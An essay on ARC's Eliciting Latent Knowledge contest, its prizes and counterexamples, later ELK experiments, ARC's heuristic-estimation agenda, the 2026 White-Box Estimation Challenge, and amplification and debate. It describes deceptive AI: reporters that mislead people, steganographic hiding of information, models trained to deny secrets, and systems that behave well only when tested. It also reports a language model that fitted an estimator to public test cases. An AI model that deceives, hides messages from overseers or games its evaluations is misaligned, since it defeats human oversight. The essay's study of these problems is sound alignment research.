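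This is a *worst-case* standard, since it rejects a strategy that fails in any possible world, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues feared that methods that work on today's systems might break down soon after AI overtakes people, leaving little time to find others. They also thought the standard made research faster, because they could reject several strategies on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

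The worst-case standard may well reject methods that would be good enough. Another commenter on the contest asked whether a counterexample would count even if someone proved that training was exponentially unlikely to produce the bad reporter. An engineer would accept those odds, but the standard might not allow for them.

Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the problem was too easy because it assumed away the hard part. Astral Codex Ten quoted his argument at length. He expected an AI's abilities to jump at some point, perhaps through something other than gradient descent, after which the reporter might be unable to interpret its concepts. He thought a reporter that could interpret them would be so capable that people would need some other way to keep it honest. Somebody who agrees with Soares has little reason to work on ELK, so newcomers have to accept some of the problem's premises even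 though it favours no particular method.

### The contest's rules

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It promised $5,000 for any strategy that could handle all the counterexamples it had listed, so an entry could win without solving ELK if defeating it required a new counterexample. The top prize was $50,000, for a proposal that ARC had not already considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to defeat it. ARC offered sums in between for promising ideas it had already considered, for proposals that came with a new counterexample, and for entries that clarified the problem in some other way.

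Entrants had to propose a strategy that would work in a world with nine unpleasant features at once, unless they could show that some of those features were impossible or inconsistent. For example, the predictor's Bayes net might be arbitrarily large, or a thief might replace the camera's view with a simulation that nothing anyone did later would reveal. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample, and every later entry would have to handle that counterexample too.

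Some of the additions came from readers. ARC gave retroactive prizes for four proposals that predated the contest: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. ARC had restated the ideas of the first three, along with some from another reader, and published one or two counterexamples to each. Later entrants had to address these counterexamples too.

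One stated purpose of the contest was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so ideas ARC already knew were also eligible for prizes. ARC encouraged questions "no matter how 'dumb'" and offered to comment on rough outlines by email if it had time. The best entrants could also expect a trip to California to meet the other winners and a chance of a job at ARC.

Understanding the problem still took a lot of work. Cotra, a co-author who wanted the report to be accessible and put her own basic questions into it, logged about 100 hours on it. She came up with the initial idea for one strategy in less than half an hour but had no time to develop it. *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, a forum post that collected suggestions for other contests, rated ELK as approachable for people with no background in machine learning. It also noted that proposals usually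 took a long time to develop and that the problem was centred on ARC's own approach.

The contest announcement drew more than a hundred comments. Some people took the vault literally. One recommended a plexiglass box with its sensors on the inside, and another wanted a chip on the diamond that would send out signed, timestamped messages. These changes would make a real vault more secure but wouldn't make an AI more honest. One group found the thief confusing, because the real worry is an AI that deceives its owner, whether or not there is a thief. Another commenter pointed out that the report had "human simulator" in a sentence where it should have had "direct translator", and the sentence has since been corrected.

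ARC first planned to stop accepting entries at the end of January, or earlier if it received more than it expected. A commenter objected that the possibility of an early close made it risky to spend weeks on a proposal. The final deadline was 15 February.

### The results

ARC's first round considered entries received before 14 January. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and $70,000 in prizes for 8 people. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. The list of payments names only seven people. The eighth may be Holden Karnofsky, whose proposals would have earned $15,000, but who was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

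Most of the entries came in during the last month. ARC received 197 proposals in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, but none of $50,000. It also gave 24 other proposals honorable mentions worth $1,000 each, which brought the total awarded to $274,000.

ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. When it announced the contest, it had described a large space of possible strategies, of which it had explored only a small fraction. The contest extended the search much less than that description would suggest. More than half of the winning entries that ARC listed belonged to one family,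 in which the reporter earns a reward for being useful to another AI.

More charitably, if entrants read the problem statement and independently arrived at ARC's own ideas, they had probably understood it, which was one of the things ARC was paying for. The report may also have steered them. It worked through about a dozen strategies, and the contest announcement advised entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough and that they should look inside the model.

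### A winning strategy and its counterexample

Marks was the only winner ARC listed under the strategy of requiring the reporter to be *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the world should change its answers only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, then a quarter, and so on. Anyone watching the video can see the screen rise in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth it goes up entirely between two frames.

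The room is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, and the direct translator reports the theft in both. The human simulator reports the theft in the first nine attempts but reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth. The camera maps states of the world to images, and a person watching has to infer the state from the image. A function can be continuous when its inverse is not, so the human simulator's answers can jump even though the world has barely changed.

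The builder can turn this into a penalty. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state on some input and *r(z)* the reporter's answer, expressed as a number, such as the position of an object. One version takes pairs of inputs whose internal states are closer together than some small distance *ε* and adds up the differences between the answers:

$$\text{penalty}(r)=\sum_{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert<\varepsilon}\lvert r(z_i)-r(z_j)\rvert$$

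This formula measures closeness inside the predictor, while the argument about the screen was about closeness in the world. The breaker only needs a case where the two differ. For example, a predictor might store its information as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" hardly changes the list, but it reverses the fact. An honest reporter then has to reverse its answer, which the formula penalizes. A human simulator can easily be smoother than an honest reporter in this case.

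A builder might respond by training the predictor to store its information in a smoother form, for instance so that small changes in its internal state make only small changes in the predicted video. ARC doubted that such a form exists in general. Its more direct objection was that the world itself isn't always smooth. A slight change in a ball's momentum can completely change where it is a few seconds later, so an honest reporter's answers may have to change abruptly even if the predictor represents the momentum smoothly. ARC allowed that some better definition of continuity might avoid these problems, but it had not seen or found one.

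ARC gave one of its largest prizes to a strategy it had defeated. This was consistent with the rules, because the prizes were for strategies that took a new assumption to defeat. In this case, the assumption was about how the predictor stores information.

### Where a prize began

It was often hard to say whether an assumption was new, as with the most popular family of proposals. These would train a second AI to perform some task using the reporter's answers, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when its answers helped. Honest answers ought to be especially useful, but a dishonest reporter could mislead people and still be just as useful by hiding information in its wording, a trick known as steganography. ARC thought this trick would essentially always be available, so it did not count it as a new assumption and gave proposals that failed this way an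 honorable mention.

Other entrants had blocked the trick by limiting the reporter to a small set of possible answers or by requiring its answers to different questions to be consistent. To cheat under those rules, a reporter would have to hide its message in its choice of a whole consistent story, for instance by making up details about the dark side of the moon that nobody could check. ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently. Those entrants received at least $5,000.

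That distinction is reasonable, but another judge could have drawn the line elsewhere, and ARC had trouble with a similar case. Several people proposed penalising reporters that depend on too much of the predictor's internal state. The counterexamples to some versions were technically different from one in ARC's report but had the same structure, and it was unclear to ARC whether those versions deserved prizes. Most of the proposals also had other components that required a more complicated counterexample, so ARC rarely had to decide.

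### How far the winners were outsiders

ARC published the winners' names without their affiliations. Its list by strategy has 32 people, one identified only as "P". It omits Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel, who both won money in the first round.

Some of the people named already worked in alignment. Abram Demski was a researcher at MIRI, and Victoria Krakovna was at DeepMind. Carl Shulman was closer to ARC, since he had discussed the ELK report with its authors before it came out.

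Karnofsky is harder to classify. He wrote *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* to encourage other people to enter. By his own account he had almost no formal technical education, but ARC thought his proposals deserved $15,000 in the first round. His result isn't good evidence that a beginner could do well, because he had spent a great deal of time discussing AI safety with people including Christiano, and had asked basic questions about a draft of the report.

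There is some evidence that the contest also drew newcomers. Marks was a doctoral student in mathematics. Another prizewinner had been on LessWrong for about a month, hadn't expected to win anything, and wrote that the award made them want to try harder at ELK.

This evidence suggests that ARC got what it wanted from people outside the organization, some of them new to the field. The list can't show how many entrants had never worked on alignment, because it includes only winners, and ARC gave a headcount only for the first round.

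### Sharing a prize

Dalrymple, better known online as davidad, received one of the retroactive prizes. He estimated that he would have been about half as likely to come up with his idea without reading an earlier comment by Viteri, so he suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money, though the rules did not require this.

The quarter comes from the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among people who produced it together. It averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Count the finished idea as worth 1, and suppose that Dalrymple alone would have been worth ½ and Viteri's comment alone nothing. If Viteri comes first he adds nothing, and if he comes second he adds ½, so his average is

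$$\tfrac12\left(0+\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac14$$

Dalrymple's share is the remaining three quarters, so Viteri's part of a $5,000 prize is $1,250. Dalrymple believed ARC had made the change, and he told the story when he congratulated the first-round winners. Viteri was one of them, winning $10,000 for his own proposal.

This is a single case, and it depended on the winner's honesty and his guess about his own thinking. But the two men could work out who had contributed what without first deciding whose research program the idea belonged to.

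### Who could judge

Anyone could submit a strategy to the contest, but ARC alone judged the submissions. According to Karnofsky, ARC consisted of Christiano and Xu when the contest opened. After it closed, ARC acknowledged that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made mistakes it lacked time to correct. It warned entrants not to treat the lack of a prize as a consistent sign that a proposal was poor.

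ARC still gave arguments for its decisions that readers could check and sometimes disputed. It had published the counterexamples before the deadline, and afterwards it explained what was wrong with each of the main families, which covered about 90% of the entries. After the thanks, the prizewinner who was new to LessWrong argued against one of ARC's counterexamples. A researcher who had never met Christiano could follow the argument about the sentence containing "not" and agree that it defeats Marks's strategy.

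An independent panel could have done most of the judging for the $5,000 prize, given ARC's list of counterexamples and some agreement about what makes an assumption new. For the $50,000 prize, a proposal had to be one that ARC hadn't already considered, and only ARC could know that. Outsiders had to submit an idea to find out whether Christiano and Xu had thought of it first.

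## What became of ELK after the contest

After the contest, researchers outside ARC used ELK's name mostly for experiments on particular language models. ARC moved toward mathematics and built its own solution program. In 2026 that program led to a second contest, in which a computer does most of the judging.

### Experiments with planted knowledge

Experimenters can get an independent record of what a model knows by planting the knowledge themselves. EleutherAI did something like this in 2023 with its "quirky" language models, which it trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. The researchers then looked for the correct answers in the models' internal calculations, and they could score every attempt because they knew which answers were wrong.

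*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) did the same for concealment. The team trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. In one family, the model writes replies that fit a female user but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. A second language model, acting as an auditor, tries to guess the secret using an elicitation technique. One of the most effective techniques was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. Samuel Marks, who won the largest prize in the first round of ARC's contest, is a co-author, so at least one of the newcomers ARC paid has kept working on the subject.

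ARC's breaker could quickly defeat that technique by describing a model that finishes any sentence with whatever a person would believe. Success on three families of models can't rule out such a model. The planted secrets are also easier to elicit because the model can already put them into English, whereas the SmartVault's predictor might represent a camera trick in terms that nobody has words for. The SmartVault's reporter could also mislead people without having been trained to keep a secret.

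These experiments address ELK's question but don't require a method to work in the worst case, so they don't solve the problem for anyone who needs one that does. They are still useful because people need to audit existing models. A technique that can't recover a deliberately planted secret is also unlikely to recover one that nobody knows about, so the failures are better evidence about ARC's problem than the successes are.

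### ARC looks for reasons instead of reports

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, took a new approach to the diamond example by asking why the model predicts a picture of a diamond. Ordinarily, the reason is that there is a diamond in the room. When someone has tampered with the camera, the model predicts the same picture but arrives at it in another way. Given an explanation of the model's predictions in cases researchers trust, a program for *mechanistic anomaly detection* would flag any new prediction that the explanation doesn't account for, even if no person could describe the trick.

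The approach works only if explanations take a form a computer can handle. Mathematical proofs would qualify, but ARC thinks proof is too strict a standard for large neural networks. Its substitute is the *heuristic argument*, which starts with an estimate that assumes quantities are unrelated and revises it when someone points out a connection between them.

An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows what this could buy. A detector labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

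$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Running the model on random inputs until a catastrophe occurred would take about a billion billion runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The resulting estimate is only as accurate as the list of known connections between the conditions. If someone noticed that two of them nearly always occur together, the estimate would rise to about 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

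ARC expects another algorithm, rather than a person, to use these explanations to calculate the estimate. It also expects that an explanation might be as large as the network it describes and just as hard to understand. Most interpretability research, by contrast, aims at a partial account that a person can follow.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around the more specific goal of estimating a network's average behaviour better than random sampling can. It wants to use these estimates in a form of training where one process searches for inputs likely to cause a catastrophe while another adjusts the model to make catastrophes rarer. Both processes need an estimate of how often catastrophes happen, and random sampling can't give a useful one when they are very rare.

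The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture behind this work. Someone who runs a network on 1/*ε*² random inputs and averages the results can expect a squared error of *ε*² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time without relying on sampling. The estimator *G* receives the network's weights *θ* and an explanation *π* that is not much longer than the weights. Its error has to satisfy

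$$\mathbb E_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

Here *M* is the network, *x* is a random input, and *c* is a randomly chosen context, which works like a question about the network. ARC's first version had no *c*, so an explanation could satisfy it by stating the answer. With *c*, an explanation has to describe the network, because there are too many possible questions for it to list every answer.

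ARC supports this claim with an imagined circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. A gap that large couldn't arise by chance if all the inputs mattered, so something about the circuit must account for it. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation identifies the bits that matter, and the estimator uses its running time to check the combinations.

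The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. In ARC's example, an estimator's explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would account for those hundred inputs and change nothing else, because it has no basis for extending the result to other inputs. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, puts this as a rule never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule has a clear appeal for anyone worried about a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

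ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. That may be enough for a small team, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives the agenda's size as one to ten full-time staff. But those opinions are much less help to an outsider who wants to know whether an algorithm counts as mechanistic.

ELK has become a small part of ARC's plan. Winer, who says he doesn't speak for the whole organization, lists five ingredients of the method ARC hopes to use to align a powerful AI. The method would monitor a network during training, turn the structure the network acquires into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to predict how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train the network to lower that predicted rate. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the ingredient that descends most directly from ELK, is last on the list and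 labeled "optional".

The program has also started to produce problems that outsiders can work on. Winer thinks the search for estimators suits academics from different fields, who could each study a kind of function they already understand. One might extend the work to transformers, the networks behind current language models, and another might study functions from condensed matter physics. A physicist could do that without believing that heuristic arguments will ever make an AI safe.

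### A former member's objections

The most detailed criticism of the program comes from David Matolcsi, who worked on it as a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after joining, he volunteered to explain the agenda to the public, but he kept putting it off because he could never present it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. By the time he wrote the explanation, he had left ARC and become very sceptical of the agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he warns that he may still be misrepresenting his former colleagues. His difficulty suggests that outsiders had little chance of understanding the program.

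The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the project, although much of the result is negative. The center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends all three of his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi's first objection was that some things have no explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is what its training data contained, and there is little more to say. But if an explanation may accept such facts without further reasons, it might also accept that the model always behaves nicely when asked to, even if the model is only pretending to be aligned. Matolcsi couldn't see how ARC would decide which facts to accept this way.

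An ARC researcher who replied at first hoped to leave this question until later, but then conceded that no realistic application could avoid it. In 2025, ARC expected to treat even some calculated facts as brute facts, such as the value of a queen in chess. In 2026, another researcher, who had returned to ARC, gave a bolder answer. ARC now thinks that it must explain everything a network computes and may take only facts about the outside data for granted. For instance, it should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess-playing model's chances of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out the games. Among facts about the data, ARC prefers the simplest. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

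Matolcsi also objected that explanations have limited space. An explanation would have to include a hidden scheme, which might not affect the model's performance in training, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect it either. He called this problem crucial and extremely hard. The 2026 reply avoids it by allowing a single explanation, roughly as large as the model, that describes everything the model has learned. Unimportant details then add to the estimator's running time but take up no space in the explanation.

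His third worry was about delegation. If the AI guarding the vault builds another AI or hires people, it may not know whether they are protecting the diamond by legitimate means, so explaining its reasoning won't show whether they are. The reply agrees. ARC offers a way to align the systems it can examine but makes no promise about any systems they build.

The replies answer the objections as Matolcsi stated them, but mainly by requiring the method to explain more. ARC now needs an explanation for everything a network has learned, rather than just the parts that matter. The researcher who replied in 2026 accepted that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious, but argued that it is also easier to falsify. The natural place to start is with untrained networks, which have learned nothing.

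### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

A network with random weights has no learned structure, so the explanation *π* can be empty and only the estimator needs to be designed. In late May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions, launched a public contest to design such estimators. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls random networks a first step. If ARC can estimate their behaviour well, it hopes to adapt the methods to each step of training. ARC's researchers have also said that if good algorithms for random networks don't exist, they want to find out soon and give up on the project.

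The networks are multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest kinds. The input *X* is a list of *n* random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a table of random weights *W* and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$h^{(0)}=X,\qquad h^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

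An entry is a program that receives a network's weights and must estimate the average value of every neuron in the last layer, 𝔼[*h*ᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾(*X*)]. No exact formula for this average exists, so AIcrowd compares the estimates with averages from running each network an enormous number of times. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

| Round | Neurons per layer × layers | Budget per network (operations) | Prizes for score | Prize at ARC's discretion |
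|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 | $20,000 |

The main prizes total $50,000 for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Entrants can also win small awards for helping others.

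The budget limits how much arithmetic an entry may do, so faster hardware gives no advantage. Running a Phase 1 network once takes about 4.2 million operations, a multiplication and an addition for each of its 32 × 256² weights, so the budget allows about 65,000 runs. The Phase 2 networks are eight times larger, but the budget grew in proportion, so it still allows about 65,000.

AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the score for each network as

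$$s=\text{MSE}\times\max\left(f,\frac{C}{B}\right)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the estimates, *C* is the computing an entry used, *B* is the budget and *f* is a floor. A lower score is better. The challenge page sets the floor at 0.5, but entrants in Phase 1 worked with 0.1.

The difference matters for methods that use little compute. An entry with a squared error of 2 × 10⁻⁶ that uses 5% of the budget would score 1 × 10⁻⁶ with a floor of 0.5 and 2 × 10⁻⁷ with a floor of 0.1. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a squared error of 2.416 × 10⁻⁷ and a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, so the compute factor was about 0.64. Plain sampling scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

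A sampler can't improve its score by running the network more often. If one run has variance *V* and costs *c*, then *n* runs give

$$\frac{V}{n}\times\frac{cn}{B}=\frac{Vc}{B}$$

and *n* drops out, as long as the entry stays above the floor. To do better, an entrant must make each run cheaper or more informative.

### Sampling takes the lead

ARC's own method for this task is *cumulant propagation*, which runs no inputs through the network. It summarizes the numbers in each layer with a few statistics, such as their averages, how they vary together and how lopsided their distribution is, and uses these to calculate the next layer's statistics. It works well on wide networks, but each layer adds some error, and the errors build up in deep networks.

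In the warm-up, the best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's method with small trained networks added. ARC then made the challenge networks four times deeper for Phase 1, expecting this to favour entrants who took the mechanistic analysis further. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledges that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling.

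The entrant jamesrahenry surveyed the published methods with the help of a language model. The survey, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), calls methods like ARC's "closed as a competitor". It cites another entrant's measurements, in which the gain from ARC's third-order version fell from a factor of 46 in four-layer networks to 1.3 in 32-layer networks.

The successful samplers chose their inputs carefully. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so the effect of an input's length can be calculated exactly and only its direction has to be sampled. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of about 66,000 very evenly spread ones, and two of those teams built the same set independently.

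Team Puffi had one of the best published scores, 9.09 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling. Its entry used evenly spread directions and a mechanistic calculation that predicts the averages in the ninth layer. The entry compares these predictions with the averages in its own sample and adjusts its final answer if they differ. According to an update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), this correction cut the squared error by 17.6%. Mechanistic analysis was useful for correcting sampling, a smaller role than ARC had intended for it.

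Team Puffi also entered a purely mechanistic estimator, which is probably the best example in either of ARC's contests of an outsider bringing in a tool from another field. It uses algebra from cosmology to add a compressed version of the fourth-order statistics to ARC's third-order method. On 30 test networks, its squared error was 77% lower than the third-order method's and 48% lower than the full fourth-order method's, with about 1/200 of the latter's compute. Its error was still nearly eight times that of the evenly spread directions on the same networks.

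That comparison doesn't account for how little compute the estimator used, about half a billion operations, which is enough for only 120 runs of the network. At the variance that jamesrahenry reports for plain sampling, 120 random runs would give a squared error of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than a hundred times that of Team Puffi's estimator. So the mechanistic method easily beats sampling on a tiny budget but loses to it on a large one, because it has no good way to use more compute to improve accuracy. The contest gives little credit for doing well on a tiny budget. AIcrowd says the floor prevents inaccurate entries that use very little compute from dominating, and ARC's family of methods fits that description fairly well at a depth of 32 layers.

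### Wider and shallower

For Phase 2, ARC and AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which AIcrowd says was meant "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive". Some entrants wanted the contest to include trained networks, which ARC had already left out. ARC replied that people could fit predictors to a known collection of trained networks, and that those predictors would be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat.

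Changing the networks was fair, because ARC had said from the start that it expected to do so between rounds, and the new networks apply to everybody. ARC is also paying to learn about methods for a later purpose that sampling can't serve. A highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave well, and then no number of sampled inputs, including 66,000 evenly spread directions, would reveal what it does elsewhere.

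The change weakens the contest as evidence for ARC's bet. The organisers predicted in the announcement that the best possible algorithms for the problem would avoid sampling entirely, "mirroring our existing results in the large width setting". If mechanistic methods win Phase 2, they will have done so on networks that the organisers chose partly to suit them. The matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for every architecture, including one 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and Phase 1 produced no published method that matches sampling there across the whole range of budgets. Still, six weeks without such a method is far from a refutation, because the principle is only that an estimator exists, and that estimator may be slower than sampling by a constant factor.

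One early Phase 2 entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), suggests that the two approaches have moved closer together. It averages a mechanistic estimate (75% weight) with a sampled one (25%), and its reported score is about 25% better than its baseline. It used 9.3% of the budget, just under a floor of 10%.

### The part that ARC judges

The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describe a separate prize for the best "algorithmic contribution", which ARC will award to the method it thinks most improves its understanding of white-box estimation. ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods. It is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code, though it would consider a sampling method based on an interesting observation about the networks' structure.

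ARC has a good reason to want the discretionary prize, which pays people to explain their programs, because a score shows that a program works but not how. One entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions from Phase 1 and found 864 that had scored better than his own, almost none of them with a published description. The census attributes the lack of descriptions to the incentives, since a high score earns money whether or not anyone else understands the program.

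But it also brings back the difficulty of 2022, because entrants compete to be the most mechanistic by the standard of the people who coined the term and haven't defined it. ARC plans to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, which could count against Team Puffi's cosmological method, because its score was ordinary. Only $30,000 of the $150,000 in main prizes depends on ARC's judgement, though, whereas all of the prize money did in 2022.

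ARC doesn't seem to regard its earlier contests as a model. In a footnote to the announcement, it says that its previous prizes "have either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda", but not which description applies to the ELK contest. It is probably "pedagogical", since ELK was the centre of ARC's agenda in 2022 and the contest was partly meant to teach newcomers the problem. That would also fit the results, because most entries explored ideas that ARC already had.

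The footnote accompanies ARC's remark that it now thinks it can make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined number step by step, and that language models are getting better at that kind of work. ARC therefore encourages entrants to use the models as much as they like, and describes the contest as partly an experiment in doing so. Entrants for the discretionary prize must be open about how much a model wrote and mark any explanation they haven't checked as guesswork.

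Some entrants relied almost entirely on language models. One said that models had done nearly all of the research, idea generation and experiments for his submission. During the warm-up he noticed a sudden improvement in the score, and a second model found that the first had fitted the estimator to the public test cases. ARC had warned that its tool for counting operations could also be hacked, and left entrants responsible for making sure their programs didn't hack it. AIcrowd tightened the rules for Phase 2 to require all computation to go through the counter.

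These safeguards matter because two entries at the top of the Phase 1 table had scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far below anything a published technique could account for. Both entries disappeared after a final rescoring in August, and jamesrahenry found no public explanation. To decide the prizes, AIcrowd reruns each team's chosen entry on new, unseen networks. Those runs were still under way for Phase 1 when Phase 2 opened, and by early October 2026 neither ARC nor AIcrowd had announced prizewinners for either phase. Phase 2 closes on 17 October, and an entrant's post on AIcrowd's forum gives 15 November as the date for naming the winners.

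## How named solution programs divide the work

In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, people outside ARC work on one piece of ARC's plan. They don't need to know much about the rest of the plan, but ARC pays for the piece only because it believes in the rest. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that much of the best science worked this way, with a group settling on a few ideas it won't question and working out everything else around them.

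### Lakatos's account

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed judging whole series of theories, which he called research programmes, instead of one theory at a time. According to PhilPapers' *Research programs*, the theories in a series share a *hard core* that nobody may modify. A *protective belt* of lesser assumptions surrounds the core. Researchers need these assumptions to apply the core to a particular case, but may replace them.

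Newtonian astronomy is the usual example. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated. They kept Newton's law of gravity, which belonged to the core, and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, which belonged to the belt. They calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that place. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

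A programme is *progressive* if changes to the belt produce new predictions and at least some of them come true, as with Neptune. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain away known failures. Lakatos didn't think one failure should end a programme, because every worthwhile programme develops alongside results it can't explain. He wanted scientists to compare rival programmes by how much progress each was making.

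A programme also comes with a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt, which is what matters most to a newcomer. An astronomer who joined the Newtonians in 1840 didn't need to think of a problem, because there were already orbits to calculate. But he had to work as though the core were true, whatever he privately thought. If the same holds in alignment, a solution program should give outsiders easier starting points than a named problem does, but only if they can work as though its core were true.

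A solution program centers on the claim that some method would work. Its closest equivalent to a confirmed prediction, like that of Neptune's existence, is a result such as a judge getting more answers right or a trained system cheating less.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, the 2018 proposal by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, repeats one cycle:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives each to a copy of the current AI assistant.
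2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Training adjusts the assistant until it can give that answer directly, without any splitting.
4. The person starts again with the improved assistant, and can now manage harder questions.

Suppose a person wants to know the shortest distance by road between two distant towns. She only has to know that the shortest route first goes through a neighbouring town. She asks the assistants how far each neighbour is from the destination, adds the distance to that neighbour, and takes the smallest total. At first the assistants are reliable only for neighbouring towns, but each round of training makes them reliable over longer distances, and nobody has to supply the correct answer for a long route. The 2018 experiments used five simple algorithmic tasks roughly like this one, with a computer program in place of the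 person.

The method's core assumption is that people can answer hard questions by combining answers to easier ones, and that training can compress the result into one system without degrading it. Someone who thinks a deep insight requires a single mind that can see all the material will expect the method to stall.

Ought, a research nonprofit, tested the question-splitting part by having people work on small pieces of a question without seeing the whole. It later turned to building an AI research assistant. Christiano moved on to ELK, for which he and his co-authors judged that amplification would not be enough. Work on debate exposed a further difficulty, obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes them as a weakness of many methods that repeatedly break a question into parts, as amplification does.

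Nobody has refuted amplification. The July 2026 version of the same paper lists it with debate as a way of strengthening human judgement with AI, but the name now seems to appear more often in such lists than in the titles of new work. It is hard to call the program degenerating by Lakatos's standard, since few people are revising its protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses at all. The idea of splitting questions has done better because debate is also based on it.

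### Debate

In the original form of debate, one AI system answers a question and supports its answer with several smaller claims. A second system disputes one of those claims as false. The first must then support that claim with still smaller ones, and this repeats until the disputed claim is one a person can check. The person judges only that claim, and the winner gets the reward.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of two systems debating a large software change. The second system objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes only the step that calls a third-party library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A human judge can look up the version in a minute without reading the rest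 of the change.

If the original answer is wrong, at least one of the claims under it must be wrong too, so an honest opponent can trace the error down to a claim the judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned this into a theorem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it as showing that a judge with limited time who watches two perfect debaters can settle any question in the class PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge could not solve most of the hard ones alone.

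The core of debate is the aim UK AISI describes, a game in which "the winning strategy is to provide honest and accurate answers". The theorem's perfect debaters belong to the belt of assumptions that can be replaced, and later theoretical work has largely consisted of replacing them with more realistic ones and working out what follows.

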